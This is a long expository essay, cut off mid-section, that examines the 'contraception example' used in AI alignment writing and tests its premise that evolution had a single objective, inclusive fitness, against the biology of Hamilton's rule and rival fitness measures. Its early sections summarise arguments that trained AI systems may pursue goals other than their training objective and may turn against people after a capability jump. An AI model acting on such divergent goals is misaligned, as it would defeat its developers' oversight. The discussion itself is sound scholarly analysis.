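# Inclusive fitness as evolution's single objective, and the contraception example

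## The contraception example and the claim it rests on

The contraception example recurs in writing on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Writers who use it argue that evolution shaped humans for one result, inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), which roughly means getting copies of one's genes into later generations. Yet humans use condoms and pills, including many who understand evolution well. These writers conclude that optimising a mind for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things, and that the same may happen when a company trains an AI.

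Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, sets the argument out as two premises and a conclusion in order to criticise it. Splitting the conclusion in two makes the steps easier to see:

1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. They use contraception, for instance, to avoid having children.
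3. So a mind can end up with goals other than the objective that produced it.
4. So developers who train an AI on some objective should not expect the AI to pursue that objective.

The inference from 3 to 4 requires AI training to resemble natural selection in whatever respect caused the divergence. Reaching 3 also requires "inclusive genetic fitness" in premise 1 to refer to something definite, because a mind can't miss a target that doesn't exist. Whether it refers to something definite is a question for evolutionary theory that facts about AI cannot settle.

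### The terms

Oxford University Press's study aid *Chapter 3 Summary* defines natural selection as a consistent difference in fitness among biological entities that differ in their characteristics. Fitness is a measure of success in surviving and reproducing. It can be calculated in several ways, which can disagree, and the simplest is to count offspring. In an example of Sotala's, 1 per cent of a moth's offspring survive to breed and each survivor leaves 300 offspring, so the moths' fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. Some moths carry a different allele (an alternative version of a gene) that makes them darker. On sooty trees the darker colour raises survival to 1.33 per cent, so their fitness is about 4. If the two types start out equally common, the ratio of dark to lighter moths grows by a factor of 4/3 every generation, and after seven generations the dark type makes up almost 90 per cent of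 the population.

These numbers are averages over many carriers. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, borrows the biologist Alan Grafen's formulation that fitness is the number of offspring a given design of animal will produce on average, not the number one individual happens to have. A dark moth that dies young in a storm does not lower the fitness of being dark. For the same reason, one childless couple does not prove anything about human fitness.

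The biologist W. D. Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in 1964 as the reproduction an organism would have had without help or harm from others, plus its effects on others' reproduction, each weighted by how closely they are related to it.

The remaining terms come from machine learning. An objective is a quantity that an optimising process raises or lowers and that can be used to rank its results. In AI training, the objective is usually a loss function, a formula that scores a model's errors, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower that score. A proxy is something an organism or AI pursues that isn't the objective but accompanied it in the past, as sweetness accompanied calories. Inner misalignment occurs when a trained system pursues a goal other than the objective it was trained on. The contraception example is meant to illustrate this failure, which is different from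 developers choosing a bad objective. In the example, the objective was clear and the training was long, but the resulting mind wanted something else.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares put it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early version of the contraception example in 2007. In *Thou Art Godshatter* he calls inclusive genetic fitness the "sole and absolute obsession" of evolution and points out that no human had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. He then asks why evolution did not produce people who care only about fitness. Such people would see no point in sex with birth control. They would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and would stop eating sweets once sweets became harmful.

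Yudkowsky thinks a creature like this is possible in principle, and he explains its absence by the order in which brains evolved their abilities. For millions of years animals learned by reinforcement, repeating whatever led to events that felt good. An animal cannot foresee that fat eaten in autumn will carry it through the winter to breed in spring, but it can learn which prey tastes best. When hominids later became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had, because adding planning to the old rewards was a far smaller change than rebuilding the system around fitness. The result was "a thousand shards of desire", such as sex, sugar, status, music and love of one's children.

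He claims a single goal only for evolution within a species. Evolution as a whole has no single purpose, since foxes evolve to catch rabbits while rabbits evolve to escape foxes. Within a species he allows no exceptions, and even survival matters only to the extent that it raises reproductive fitness.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's numbered list, hosted by MIRI, of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, relies more heavily on the example. In item 15, he argues that humans broke with fitness only after they took up farming, which he places about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. A burst of technology that included contraception then arrived too fast for selection to respond, and he expects many alignment problems to surface together in the same way after a sharp gain in AI capability. In item 16, he argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not put a representation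 of that function inside the AI. His evidence is humans, the only case he recognises of an optimising process producing general intelligence. He states premise 1 in its most demanding form, calling fitness a "very exact, very simple loss function" and adding a few items later that hominids in their ancestral environment were optimised for "this one thing and nothing else".

Humans did not adopt fitness as their goal once they understood it, which answers the objection that apes failed to pursue it only because they could not understand it. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, makes this point in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), an essay on what he calls the sharp left turn, a predicted moment when an AI's abilities start to work far outside the situations it was trained on and its good behaviour fails to keep up. In his "central analogy", apes ate from hunger and mated for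 pleasure, and their descendants, once able to reason about fitness, went on doing both for the old reasons and invented condoms. He notes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but nobody is eager to replace the enjoyment of a good meal with a calculation about descendants.

Chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about the analogy. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the chapter's main human example is sucralose. Ancestors who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, so selection left their descendants with a taste for sugar, and those descendants then made a sweetener that contains no energy. Soares makes the same point with Oreos and Doritos on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The food examples rely on much less evolutionary theory than the contraception example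 does. They assume only that calories helped people survive, so they would hold whichever measure of fitness is correct.

*A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book, returns to contraception to answer the objection that most humans do want children. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible, for example by donating to every sperm bank that will take them. They also imagine a medical treatment that makes a child immune to disease by replacing all the DNA in the child's cells with other molecular machinery. They expect parents to welcome it, and conclude that people care about children and families but have no real interest in their genes.

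This is a forecast about a technology nobody has, so it carries less weight than the observed use of birth control. It also changes how fitness is measured. A couple with eight treated children would have high fitness if fitness means offspring, but none if it means copies of DNA. The paper treats the second reading as obviously right, and much of the trouble with premise 1 comes from choices like this.

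The argument is now familiar enough to be made fun of. In the written dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), one character says that humans were optimised "for one thing only" and the other complains of having heard this for fifteen years. Critics of the 2025 book still treat it as the main argument to answer. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, for example, opens by restating chapter 4 with condoms in place of sucralose.

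### Carrying out old behaviours

Premise 2 rests on a distinction that evolutionary psychologists drew well before anyone applied it to AI. An animal might pursue fitness by working out which action would leave the most descendants and taking it. Or it might do the kinds of thing that raised its ancestors' fitness, whatever those things lead to now. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky holds that organisms do the second. For example, human taste buds are adapted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, and people still follow their tastes now that chocolate is cheap. He credits the title's phrase to the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

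Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, trace the opposite view to a confusion of levels. Selection favours designs that spread, which looks a little like goal-seeking, and some mechanisms in animals really do seek goals, so people can mistake evolution's "goal" for the animal's. Their best illustration comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children who grew up together in small groups from their earliest years took no sexual interest in one another as adults. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism that treats long closeness in early childhood as a sign of kinship and dampens desire. The sign was reliable among foragers, where the mechanism prevented incest, but on the kibbutz the mechanism ruled out suitable partners. In their view, whether that helped or harmed anyone's reproduction is irrelevant to explaining why it happened.

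Symons makes the same distinction between an adaptation, which is a claim about the past, and present usefulness. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone today. He cites field reports on the Efe, foragers of the Ituri Forest, some of whom would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back, all for half a day's supply of tobacco and cannabis. A researcher who expects behaviour to serve fitness has to look for a hidden benefit, but Symons sees no need for one, since no theory ever implied that smoking should be useful. Contraception fits the same pattern, because it is a new way to satisfy old desires without reproducing.

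Not everyone in the field agreed. Tooby and Cosmides quote the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species could come from following one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible, under different local conditions. They also quote Austin Hughes, who considered past advantage a weak explanation for present behaviour. If Dunbar's rule held for people with access to birth control, small families would have to be a way of rearing more surviving descendants, which would cast doubt on premise 2. Fertility data can test whether small families have that effect.

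If the tests favour Tooby and Cosmides, they establish premise 2 but do not support premise 1, because the claim that animals do not aim at fitness can be true even if there is no single quantity for them to aim at. Tooby and Cosmides themselves deny, in a footnote, that an individual organism has a fitness at all. They point out that in sexual species, different sets of genes in one body can reach the next generation by different routes or with different probabilities, so no way of building the body is best for all of them. Tooby and Cosmides, two of the contraception argument's main sources, therefore reject a common reading of its opening line.

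### What a single objective would have to be

Premise 1 bundles several claims together. If inclusive fitness is one coherent objective of the kind a loss function is, it should meet five conditions:

1. It has a definite value in every case, including cases where organisms affect one another's reproduction in complicated ways.
2. Rival ways of measuring it agree, at least about which of two designs does better.
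3. Selection raises it over time, or settles where it is highest.
4. It has one beneficiary, so that what counts as success for the organism also counts as success for the genes inside it.
5. The evolutionary record picks it out from rival objectives that would have produced the same history.

A simple image classifier meets these conditions. Its single loss function gives a number for any setting of the network's weights. Training pushes that number down, and the number scores the network as a whole. Anyone unsure what the objective was can read the code.

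The last condition is harder to check than it seems because evolution has no code to read. Eating well, staying alive, mating, raising children and leaving gene copies mostly went together in the ancestral environment. The contraception argument depends on treating gene copies as the objective and everything else as a proxy, and that distinction has to be justified. Sotala rejects it, holding that evolution selects for particular traits and that fitness only measures how strongly it selects for them.

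It is equally easy to overlook which entity benefits, because alignment writers apply "IGF" sometimes to organisms and sometimes to genes. In *An Alien God*, another of Yudkowsky's essays from 2007, the unit is the gene. A gene may spread if it makes its carrier give up one unit of resources so that a brother gains three. *Thou Art Godshatter* also describes evolution as promoting genes by the number of copies they produce, but the fitness-maximiser it imagines is a whole person who makes plans. The two usages are interchangeable only if the same things benefit genes and the organisms that carry them.

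The argument may not depend on all five conditions. Someone who decides against children and does nothing to help relatives raise theirs will score low on almost any measure of reproductive success, so the choice of measure hardly matters in that case. If the conclusion is only that learned goals can differ from what selection favoured, a rough and partly ambiguous objective may be enough. One reader takes this position in a reply to Sotala's essay, conceding that "IGF is the objective" is sloppy shorthand but still finding natural selection a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment. The stronger conclusion that evolution shows goals will differ drastically requires more, because calling a difference drastic assumes some scale for measuring it. *AGI Ruin*, which refers to a "very exact, very simple loss function", relies on nearly all five conditions.

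## How inclusive fitness is defined, and when the definition works

A honeybee worker gathers pollen for her mother's larvae and has no young of her own. If fitness is a count of offspring, hers is zero, which makes it hard to explain how selection could have produced her. W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 that the larvae share many of the worker's alleles, so an allele that disposes workers to help can spread through the relatives who benefit. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had reportedly joked earlier that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, but Hamilton turned the idea into a quantity, inclusive fitness. To serve as an objective as a loss function does, that quantity must first have a definite value in every case, including when several animals produce the same offspring together.

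### Hamilton's definition, step by step

Hamilton starts with the number of adult offspring an organism actually produces. He removes the effects of its neighbours' help and harm, then adds the organism's own effects on their reproduction, each multiplied by its relatedness to the neighbour affected. In the passage Wild and West (2026) quote in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, these relatedness values are 1 for a clone, 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling, 1/8 for a cousin and 0 for a neighbour whose kinship is negligible.

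Suppose a bird would rear 4 chicks if left to herself. She helps her full sister, which costs her 1 chick and allows the sister to rear 3 more. The sister helps her in return on the same terms, so the bird rears 4 − 1 + 3 = 6 chicks. Inclusive fitness excludes the 3 chicks she owes to her sister's help, which leaves 3. It includes the 3 extra chicks her sister rears because of her help, but counts each as half, which adds 1.5. Her inclusive fitness is therefore 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. Had she not helped, it would have been 4.

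Hamilton's rule gives the same difference directly. Selection favours a social trait when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the actor. Here r = 1/2, b = 3 and c = 1, so rb − c = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If the recipient were a half-sister, r would be 1/4 and rb would be 0.75, which is less than the cost, so selection would act against helping.

Rubin, in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, explains that relatedness measures genetic similarity relative to the rest of the population, which is easy to confuse with the chance that two animals share an allele. It can be written as the probability that a carrier's partner has the allele minus the probability that a non-carrier's partner has it. Suppose half of a population has an allele for helping. In a simple model with one copy of each gene per animal, a carrier's full sister has the allele with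 probability 3/4 and a non-carrier's full sister with probability 1/4, so r = 1/2. For strangers, both probabilities are 1/2, so r = 0. Half of all strangers carry the allele, but helping strangers benefits rival alleles just as much.

Biologists can reach the same prediction without removing or adding any offspring. They use neighbour-modulated fitness, which counts all the offspring an organism actually has, including those it could rear only because others helped. For the bird above, it is 6. When helpers are rare, a helper's full sister has about an even chance of being a helper too, so half of all helpers rear 6 chicks and the other half, whose sisters do not help them, rear 3. Helpers average 4.5 chicks, while non-helpers, whose sisters almost never help, average 4. The advantage is half a chick, as before.

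Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, report that most theorists regard the two methods as equivalent and that many now prefer the neighbour-modulated count because it is easier to apply. Under that count, a helper whose sister doesn't help her has 3 chicks through no fault of her own. Her inclusive fitness is 4.5 whether or not her sister helps, because it includes only the effects of her own behaviour. Birch and Okasha see this as the main attraction of inclusive fitness. A biologist can imagine being the animal and ask which action would raise its inclusive fitness, so behaviour that lowers the animal's own reproduction can still look purposeful. An argument that treats fitness as something humans might have pursued needs a quantity like this, which depends on what the individual does.

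Many summaries of inclusive fitness leave out the stripping and describe it as an organism's own offspring plus its relatives' offspring, discounted by relatedness. The bird would then score 6 + (1/2 × 6) = 9, a total that includes chicks her sister would have reared anyway and counts the effects of helping twice. Wild and West show that this error can reverse a prediction. Among full siblings, the faulty sum gives an allele for helping a net benefit of b − c instead of b/2 − c. With b = 3 and c = 2, that is +1 instead of −0.5, which wrongly implies that helping will spread. *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* (Levin, Caro and colleagues, 2019) finds that verbal arguments about whether parents' separation makes their young beg less honestly are open to this mistake. In humans, a childless aunt gains no inclusive fitness from nieces who would have been born and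 raised without her.

### When two animals cause the same offspring

The bird's score was easy to work out because each chick had one cause. Now suppose two sisters share a nest. Alone, each would rear 1 offspring, but together they rear 5, because one can guard while the other forages. If we credit each sister with the offspring that would be lost without her, each gets 5 − 1 = 4, which makes 8 credits for 5 offspring. If we credit each only with what she could rear alone, there are 2 credits, and neither sister gets credit for the other 3 offspring. An equal split of 2.5 each gives the right total, but nothing in the facts of the case requires the split to be equal.

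The problem would not arise if each sister's work added 2.5 offspring whether or not the other was there. Removing either sister would then mean 2.5 fewer offspring, and the credits would add up to 5. This example satisfies additivity, the assumption that an organism's reproductive success is a sum of separate parts, each caused by one actor. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, argues that Hamilton's definition requires additivity. He adds a second requirement, which theorists call actor's control, that the size of each part must depend only on the actor's genes, not the recipient's.

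Birch uses alarm calls as an example of a failure. A bird that calls reveals its position to the predator, and then benefits less when a neighbour calls. How much a bird benefits from a neighbour's call therefore depends on whether it also calls, which depends partly on its own genes, so there is no fixed benefit b to credit to the neighbour.

Such cases are not unusual. *Limitations of inclusive fitness* (Allen, Nowak and Wilson, 2013) mentions insect queens whose reproduction may require coordinated groups of specialised workers, and experiments in which the effects of cooperation among microbes were not additive. Human children are probably another example, since they often depend on two parents and other relatives at once. Some of the theory's defenders acknowledge the difficulty. Birch quotes Alan Grafen, who has done much to put inclusive fitness on a mathematical footing, as writing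 in 2006 that additivity "is not in general a realistic assumption" and that how to define inclusive fitness without it remained unsettled.

### A version of Hamilton's rule that cannot fail

This weakness became the subject of a public dispute in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson wrote in *Nature* that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". Wilson had once been an enthusiastic supporter of Hamilton's theory. In a reply, 137 signatories accused the three of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence, and argued that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection. Andy Gardner and colleagues argued in a separate paper that the rule requires no restrictive assumptions.

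Birch and Okasha think both sides were right, because each side was writing about a different rule. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson took b and c to be fixed payoffs in a model, like the 3 chicks and 1 chick above. With that meaning, rb > c is exact only if payoffs are additive. Gardner and colleagues took b and c to be regression coefficients, the slopes of a straight-line fit to a population's data.

The regression version works as follows. Let pᵢ be 1 if animal i carries the allele and 0 if it does not, let p′ᵢ be the average of the same score among its social partners, and let wᵢ be its number of offspring. A statistician fits the equation

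wᵢ = w₀ − c pᵢ + b p′ᵢ + eᵢ

by choosing w₀, c and b so that the squares of the leftover errors eᵢ add up to as little as possible. The change in the allele's frequency over one generation, Δp̄, follows from an identity that George Price published in 1970. If offspring inherit the allele without bias, average fitness times Δp̄ equals the covariance between w and p, meaning the extent to which carriers have more offspring than non-carriers. Putting the fitted equation into Price's identity gives

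w̄ Δp̄ = (rb − c) var(p),

where r is the covariance of p′ and p divided by the variance of p. The errors drop out because the fitting method guarantees that they have no correlation with p. Since w̄ and var(p) are both positive, the allele spreads exactly when rb > c. The derivation makes no assumption about how the animals affect one another, and for that reason no pattern of behaviour can violate the result.

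For the same reason, it cannot predict anything by itself. To calculate b and c, one must already know how many offspring each animal had, and therefore whether the allele spread. Birch compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. A state-by-state breakdown is informative, but it does not forecast the national result. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, similarly concludes that the rule has no exceptions if costs and benefits are defined by regression, but that it can fail if they are defined by what would have happened had the animal acted otherwise.

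Allen and colleagues go further and argue that the regression coefficients can misdescribe what animals do. They imagine a "jealous" type that seeks out unusually fertile neighbours and attacks them, which reduces the victim's offspring from 5 to 4 and the attacker's from 1 to 0. Victims still have more offspring than average, so having a jealous partner is associated with high fertility. The regression gives a positive b and a positive c, which classifies the attack as costly cooperation. A "nurse" type that raises a failing neighbour's expected offspring from 0 to 0.5, and lowers its own by 0.5, is classified as spiteful because its patients still do poorly. In both cases the regression reflects which partners the animal chooses rather than how its act affects them.

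Birch accepts all of this and still defends the regression rule as a way to sort explanations. If a trait spreads even though it leaves its bearers with fewer offspring, a biologist who knows the rule will look either for benefits that reach other carriers or for some cause other than selection, such as migration or chance. The rule is useful for this, but it does not give organisms a score. Birch and Okasha point out that the regression b and c depend on gene frequencies across the whole population. If they defined inclusive fitness, an animal's score for a given act would change whenever those frequencies did, and the animal would no longer control it. The definition of inclusive fitness therefore still depends on additivity, even though the regression version of Hamilton's rule always holds.

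### More terms in the rule

An alternative is to let the rule grow with the biology. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives a whole family of rules, one for each way in which an animal's fitness might depend on its own genes and its partner's. The simplest covers traits with no social effects. Adding a term for the partner's genes gives the classical rb > c. If the effect of two helpers together differs from the sum of their separate effects, the rule needs another term:

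rb + [r + (1 − r)p̄]d > c,

where p̄ is the share of helpers in the population and d is the extra gain or loss to each animal when both partners help. David Queller proposed this rule in 1985.

The bird example shows what the extra term does. Keep r = 1/2, b = 3 and c = 1, but suppose that two sisters who both help get in each other's way, so that each ends up with 0.8 fewer chicks than the simple sum. Then d = −0.8. When helpers are very rare, the left side of the rule exceeds the right by 0.1 and helping spreads. When a quarter of the population helps, the two sides are equal. When nearly everyone helps, the balance is −0.3 and selection works against it. The classical rule with regression coefficients gets each of these verdicts right too, but only because its b and c shift as the population changes:

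| Share of population that helps | Regression b | Regression c | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.73 | 1.27 | +0.10 |
| One quarter | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Almost all | 2.47 | 1.53 | −0.30 |

The birds behave the same way in every row, yet b and c change. Van Veelen treats this as a sign of fitting the wrong model. In the longer rule, b, c and d keep their values, and only the term that describes the population changes. Every rule in the family gives the correct direction of selection in every case, so generality is no reason to prefer the classical one. He proposes choosing the rule whose terms describe the actual interaction.

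*eLife* published the paper with its reviews, which show that the field is far from agreement. One anonymous reviewer of van Veelen's first version called the full generality of Hamilton's rule the majority view and saw no point in improving the fit of a result that is already exact. Another sided with van Veelen, who had granted that the classical rule always holds but questioned whether its terms mean anything. In the commentary *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, Allen (2025), the first author of the 2013 critique, welcomes the framework for its realism but observes that it still does not predict the outcome of selection, which has to be known in advance.

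Van Veelen's solution describes the spread of alleles accurately by giving up a fixed formula, which makes it harder to claim that evolution had one simple objective. The number of terms depends on the trait, and one of the terms in the example depends on how many others already have the trait.

### Small differences

Birch instead proposes to save Hamilton's definition by applying it only to very small changes. He gives the algebra in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement* (2019), using the alarm call again. Suppose that ordinary birds call with probability q when they see a predator, and that a mutant calls slightly more often, with probability q + δ. Let C be the cost of calling, B the benefit to a listener, and D the amount by which a listener's benefit falls if it has also called. The mutant's extra calling costs it δC and gives an ordinary listener δB. A listener that is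 also a mutant gets δB − δ²D, because the reduction D applies only when both birds make an extra call.

If δ is 0.01, then δ² is 0.0001, and the δ² term is small enough to ignore. The benefit is then about δB whoever receives it, so additivity is again a good approximation, and the mutant's inclusive fitness changes by rδB − δC. Theorists call the assumption that δ is small "weak selection", or more exactly "δ-weak selection", because "weak selection" has other meanings.

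Critics find the move suspicious because it supports one doubtful assumption with another. Birch replies that Hamilton had a separate reason for it. Like Darwin and the statistician R. A. Fisher, Hamilton thought that complex adaptations arise through many small changes. Fisher compared this to focusing a microscope by turning a knob at random. A tiny turn has an even chance of sharpening the image, but a large one will probably overshoot even if it goes the right way. Motoo Kimura later pointed out that chance often eliminates mutations with small effects. H. Allen Orr showed that larger steps are common early on, when a population is far from the best available design, and that steps shrink as it gets closer, so Birch's defence covers the later stages better than the earlier ones.

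Where the assumption holds, inclusive fitness can serve as a consistent standard of improvement when simpler measures cannot. Birch imagines a social behaviour that evolves in three stages. Selection first improves what the animal does for itself, then increases its help to relatives, and then reduces the number of offspring it loses by helping. The animal's own offspring count is the wrong standard for the second stage, because it falls then, and the recipient's offspring count is the wrong standard for the first and third. Inclusive fitness rises with every successful mutation in all three stages. Birch calls it a criterion for improvement, but he leaves open how often selection achieves any improvement, let alone the best possible design.

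This is the most convincing defence of the definition, but it also limits what the definition can do. Under weak selection, inclusive fitness ranks a mutant against the ordinary type it barely differs from, whereas a loss function can score any two settings of a network, however far apart. Inclusive fitness is then more like the slope of a hillside at one spot than a map of its height. Modern humans are very different from Yudkowsky's imagined people who care only about descendants, so the approximation doesn't apply to a comparison between them. We can still say roughly that people who neither have children nor help to raise any do badly by inclusive fitness, but this defence doesn't support finer claims about how far human behaviour falls short.

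### What to strip

Even the first step of the definition is now disputed. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions argued in 2019 that it leads to absurd results. In their example, only one animal in a pair can breed, and it raises 2 offspring only if the other helps. The first animal chooses its role and the second takes the other. If the first breeds, its 2 offspring depend entirely on its partner's help, so stripping leaves it with 0. If it helps, it gets credit for its partner's 2 offspring, worth 2r, so helping always scores higher, which cannot be right.

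Fromhage and Jennions proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an organism's own offspring, including those it has because of others' help. It then adds the organism's effects on others' offspring, weighted by relatedness. This reintroduces double counting, which they handle by asking how the total would change if only that organism behaved differently.

Wild and West, writing in November 2026, reply that the absurdity comes from stripping too much. On their reading, Hamilton removed only the social effects peculiar to one individual's surroundings and kept those that the average member of the population also experiences. An animal in the pair that becomes more inclined to help than average gives up offspring at a rate of 2 and gains at a rate of 2r. Since −2 + 2r is negative whenever r is below 1, it does better to breed. Wild and West also show that Fromhage and Jennions's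 correction leads back to the usual inclusive-fitness result in the cases they examine. The two readings of stripping agree in the example of the helpful birds, because the ordinary bird gave no help and there was no average effect to keep.

Wild and West make the stronger case, since their version agrees with population genetics. But it makes an organism's score relative to what is normal in its population, and it still relies on additivity and usually on weak selection. For joint effects, they describe a convention that divides the surplus equally between actor and recipient, which would give the two nesting sisters 2.5 each. The same convention divides the benefit of a termite worker's help between the worker and the queen. Birch, explaining Hamilton's procedure, credits the larvae in an insect colony to the workers who rear them and not to the queen. Two sympathetic accounts of the same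 definition therefore assign the same offspring differently, and insect colonies are the kind of case inclusive fitness was meant to explain.

### How "genetic" got into the phrase

Hamilton used the term "inclusive fitness", as do the biologists and philosophers in this dispute. AI alignment writing usually calls it "inclusive genetic fitness". Yudkowsky used the longer term in *Thou Art Godshatter* in 2007 and again in *AGI Ruin* in 2022, and Soares shortened it to IGF in his essay on the sharp left turn the same year. Adding "genetic" encourages readers to think of a count of gene copies. The addition is understandable, since Hamilton's reasoning was about the spread of genes, but he defined inclusive fitness as a property of an individual organism, and genes enter that definition only through the weights.

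Biologists have also applied the term to different things. According to Birch, Queller prefers to treat inclusive fitness as a property of a trait or strategy, while Erol Akçay and Jeremy Van Cleve prefer to treat it as a property of a lineage. They argue openly for these changes, whereas alignment writers tend to switch between genes and organisms without comment. For example, Yudkowsky describes a gene that reduces its carrier's fitness by one unit and raises a brother's by three. This is Hamilton's rule with r = 1/2, b = 3 and c = 1, and it explains the success of an allele, but his imagined fitness-maximiser is a person.

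An allele's rate of increase is well defined however complex the interactions are, because it can be calculated by counting copies before and after. But as Birch notes, this growth rate belongs to an allele or genotype and makes no sense as a standard for improving a whole organism. A human body contains thousands of genes, each with its own growth rate. Hamilton's quantity does score the whole organism, so it is the one a person could conceivably pursue or neglect, but it has an exact value only when effects are additive. Yudkowsky's "very exact, very simple loss function" is therefore a fair description of counting copies of one allele, but not of the quantity that humans are supposed to have failed to adopt as their goal.

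## Rival measures of fitness and when they disagree

Hamilton's definition determines who gets credit for an offspring, but not how much a later offspring counts. Suppose the helpful bird gives up 1 chick this year and her full sister rears the 3 extra chicks next year. By the simple rule, rb is 1.5 and the cost is 1, so helping spreads. But if the population doubles every year, a chick reared next year is half as large a share of the population as one reared now. This reduces rb to 0.75, so selection acts against helping. Inclusive fitness therefore needs an underlying measure of reproductive success, and biologists use several.

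| Measure | What it is |
|---|---|
| Realised offspring | The number of offspring one individual actually has |
| Expected offspring | The average of the numbers it might have, weighted by their probabilities |
| Absolute fitness | The expected number of surviving offspring over one full life cycle |
| Relative fitness | A type's absolute fitness divided by the population average |
| Lifetime output (R₀) | Expected offspring over a whole life, however early or late they arrive |
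| Growth rate (r) | How fast a type multiplies per unit of calendar time |
| Geometric mean fitness | The constant yearly factor that would produce the same total growth as a run of varying years |
| Reproductive value | An individual's expected contribution to distant generations, given its age or sex |
| Invasion fitness | The growth rate of a rare new type in the conditions that the established type creates |

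Some measures of fitness are inputs to a model and others are results. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* that a modeller usually assigns a short-term quantity, such as expected offspring, and then derives a long-term one. Haldane did this in 1927 when he gave a new mutation a small advantage s and calculated that its chance of escaping early extinction is about 2s. The more general formula is 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in offspring number. With a 2 per cent advantage and a variance of 1, a mutation has a 4 per cent chance. With a variance of 4, it has a 1 per cent chance, although its carriers have the same expected number of offspring.

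Lifetime output and growth rate can disagree even in the simplest life histories. If adults give birth at a rate b and die at a rate d, lifetime output is b/d and the growth rate is b − d. A type with b = 0.2 and d = 0.1 per year has a lifetime output of 2 and a growth rate of 0.1. Doubling both rates leaves lifetime output at 2 but doubles the growth rate, which helps after a disaster has emptied the habitat.

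The choice of measure also matters in the laboratory. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* compares per-generation and per-growth-cycle estimates of microbes' relative fitness, using data on yeast and on a long-running evolution experiment with bacteria. In both data sets, the two methods sometimes rank the same strains differently.

### Good averages and bad years

Suppose a steady type of annual plant doubles every year, while a variable type multiplies by 3.5 in good years and only replaces itself in bad ones. Good and bad years are equally common. The variable type has the higher yearly average, (1 + 3.5)/2 = 2.25. Yet after five good and five bad years, in any order, the steady type has grown 2¹⁰ = 1,024-fold and the variable type 3.5⁵, or about 525-fold. Growth compounds, so long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which is 2 for the steady type and √(1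 × 3.5), or about 1.87, for the variable type.

If each year's weather is independent of the last, the yearly average still gives the variable type's expected growth. Over ten years this is 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,325-fold, which is more than three times the steady type's. A minority of very lucky runs accounts for this high average. In most runs the variable type ends up with fewer descendants than the steady type, finishing ahead in about 38 per cent of ten-year runs and about 14 per cent of hundred-year runs.

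This result depends on a bad year hitting every plant of the variable type at once. If each plant's luck were independent and the type were common, about half its plants would do well every year, so the type would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year and overtake the steady type. Each plant has the same chances in both cases, but the winner changes because it depends on whether plants of the same type share their luck, which a single plant's expected number of offspring doesn't capture.

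When bad luck hits a whole population at once, skipping reproduction can be the better strategy. Smith and colleagues model a plant whose seeds either germinate or wait in the soil, where some die. If every year is good, the best strategy is for all seeds to germinate at once. If seedlings leave no offspring in drought years, a type whose seeds all germinate dies out in the first drought, so a type that holds some back, which biologists call bet-hedging, has the higher long-run growth rate.

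The best fraction of seeds for a plant to leave dormant also depends on the measure of fitness. The germination rate that gives a new mutant the best chance of taking over the population is lower than the rate that maximises its long-run growth. A higher germination rate makes the mutant's numbers swing more from year to year, and a small lineage may not survive the swings.

### Early and late breeders

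The timing of reproduction can reverse a fitness ranking even if every year is the same. Suppose early breeders leave 2 offspring at age 1 and then die, late breeders leave 3 at age 2 and then die, and nothing kills either type before it breeds. Late breeders have the higher lifetime output. But early breeders double every year, while late breeders triple every two years, a factor of √3 (about 1.73) per year. In an empty habitat, early breeders would multiply by 1,024 in ten years and late breeders by 243.

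No population can grow like this for long. In *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific* (1995), Mylius and Diekmann showed that the way crowding affects the animals determines which measure selection maximises. In *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (2004), Diekmann works through a model of annual and biennial organisms that fits the numbers above.

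Suppose first that crowding kills only newborns, and at the same rate for both types. In a stable population of early breeders, each adult's 2 newborns must leave 1 survivor, so half of all newborns die. A late breeder that enters this population has 3 newborns, of which 1.5 survive on average, so its type spreads. In a stable population of late breeders, only a third of newborns survive. An early breeder's 2 newborns there leave 2/3 of a survivor on average, so its type dies out.

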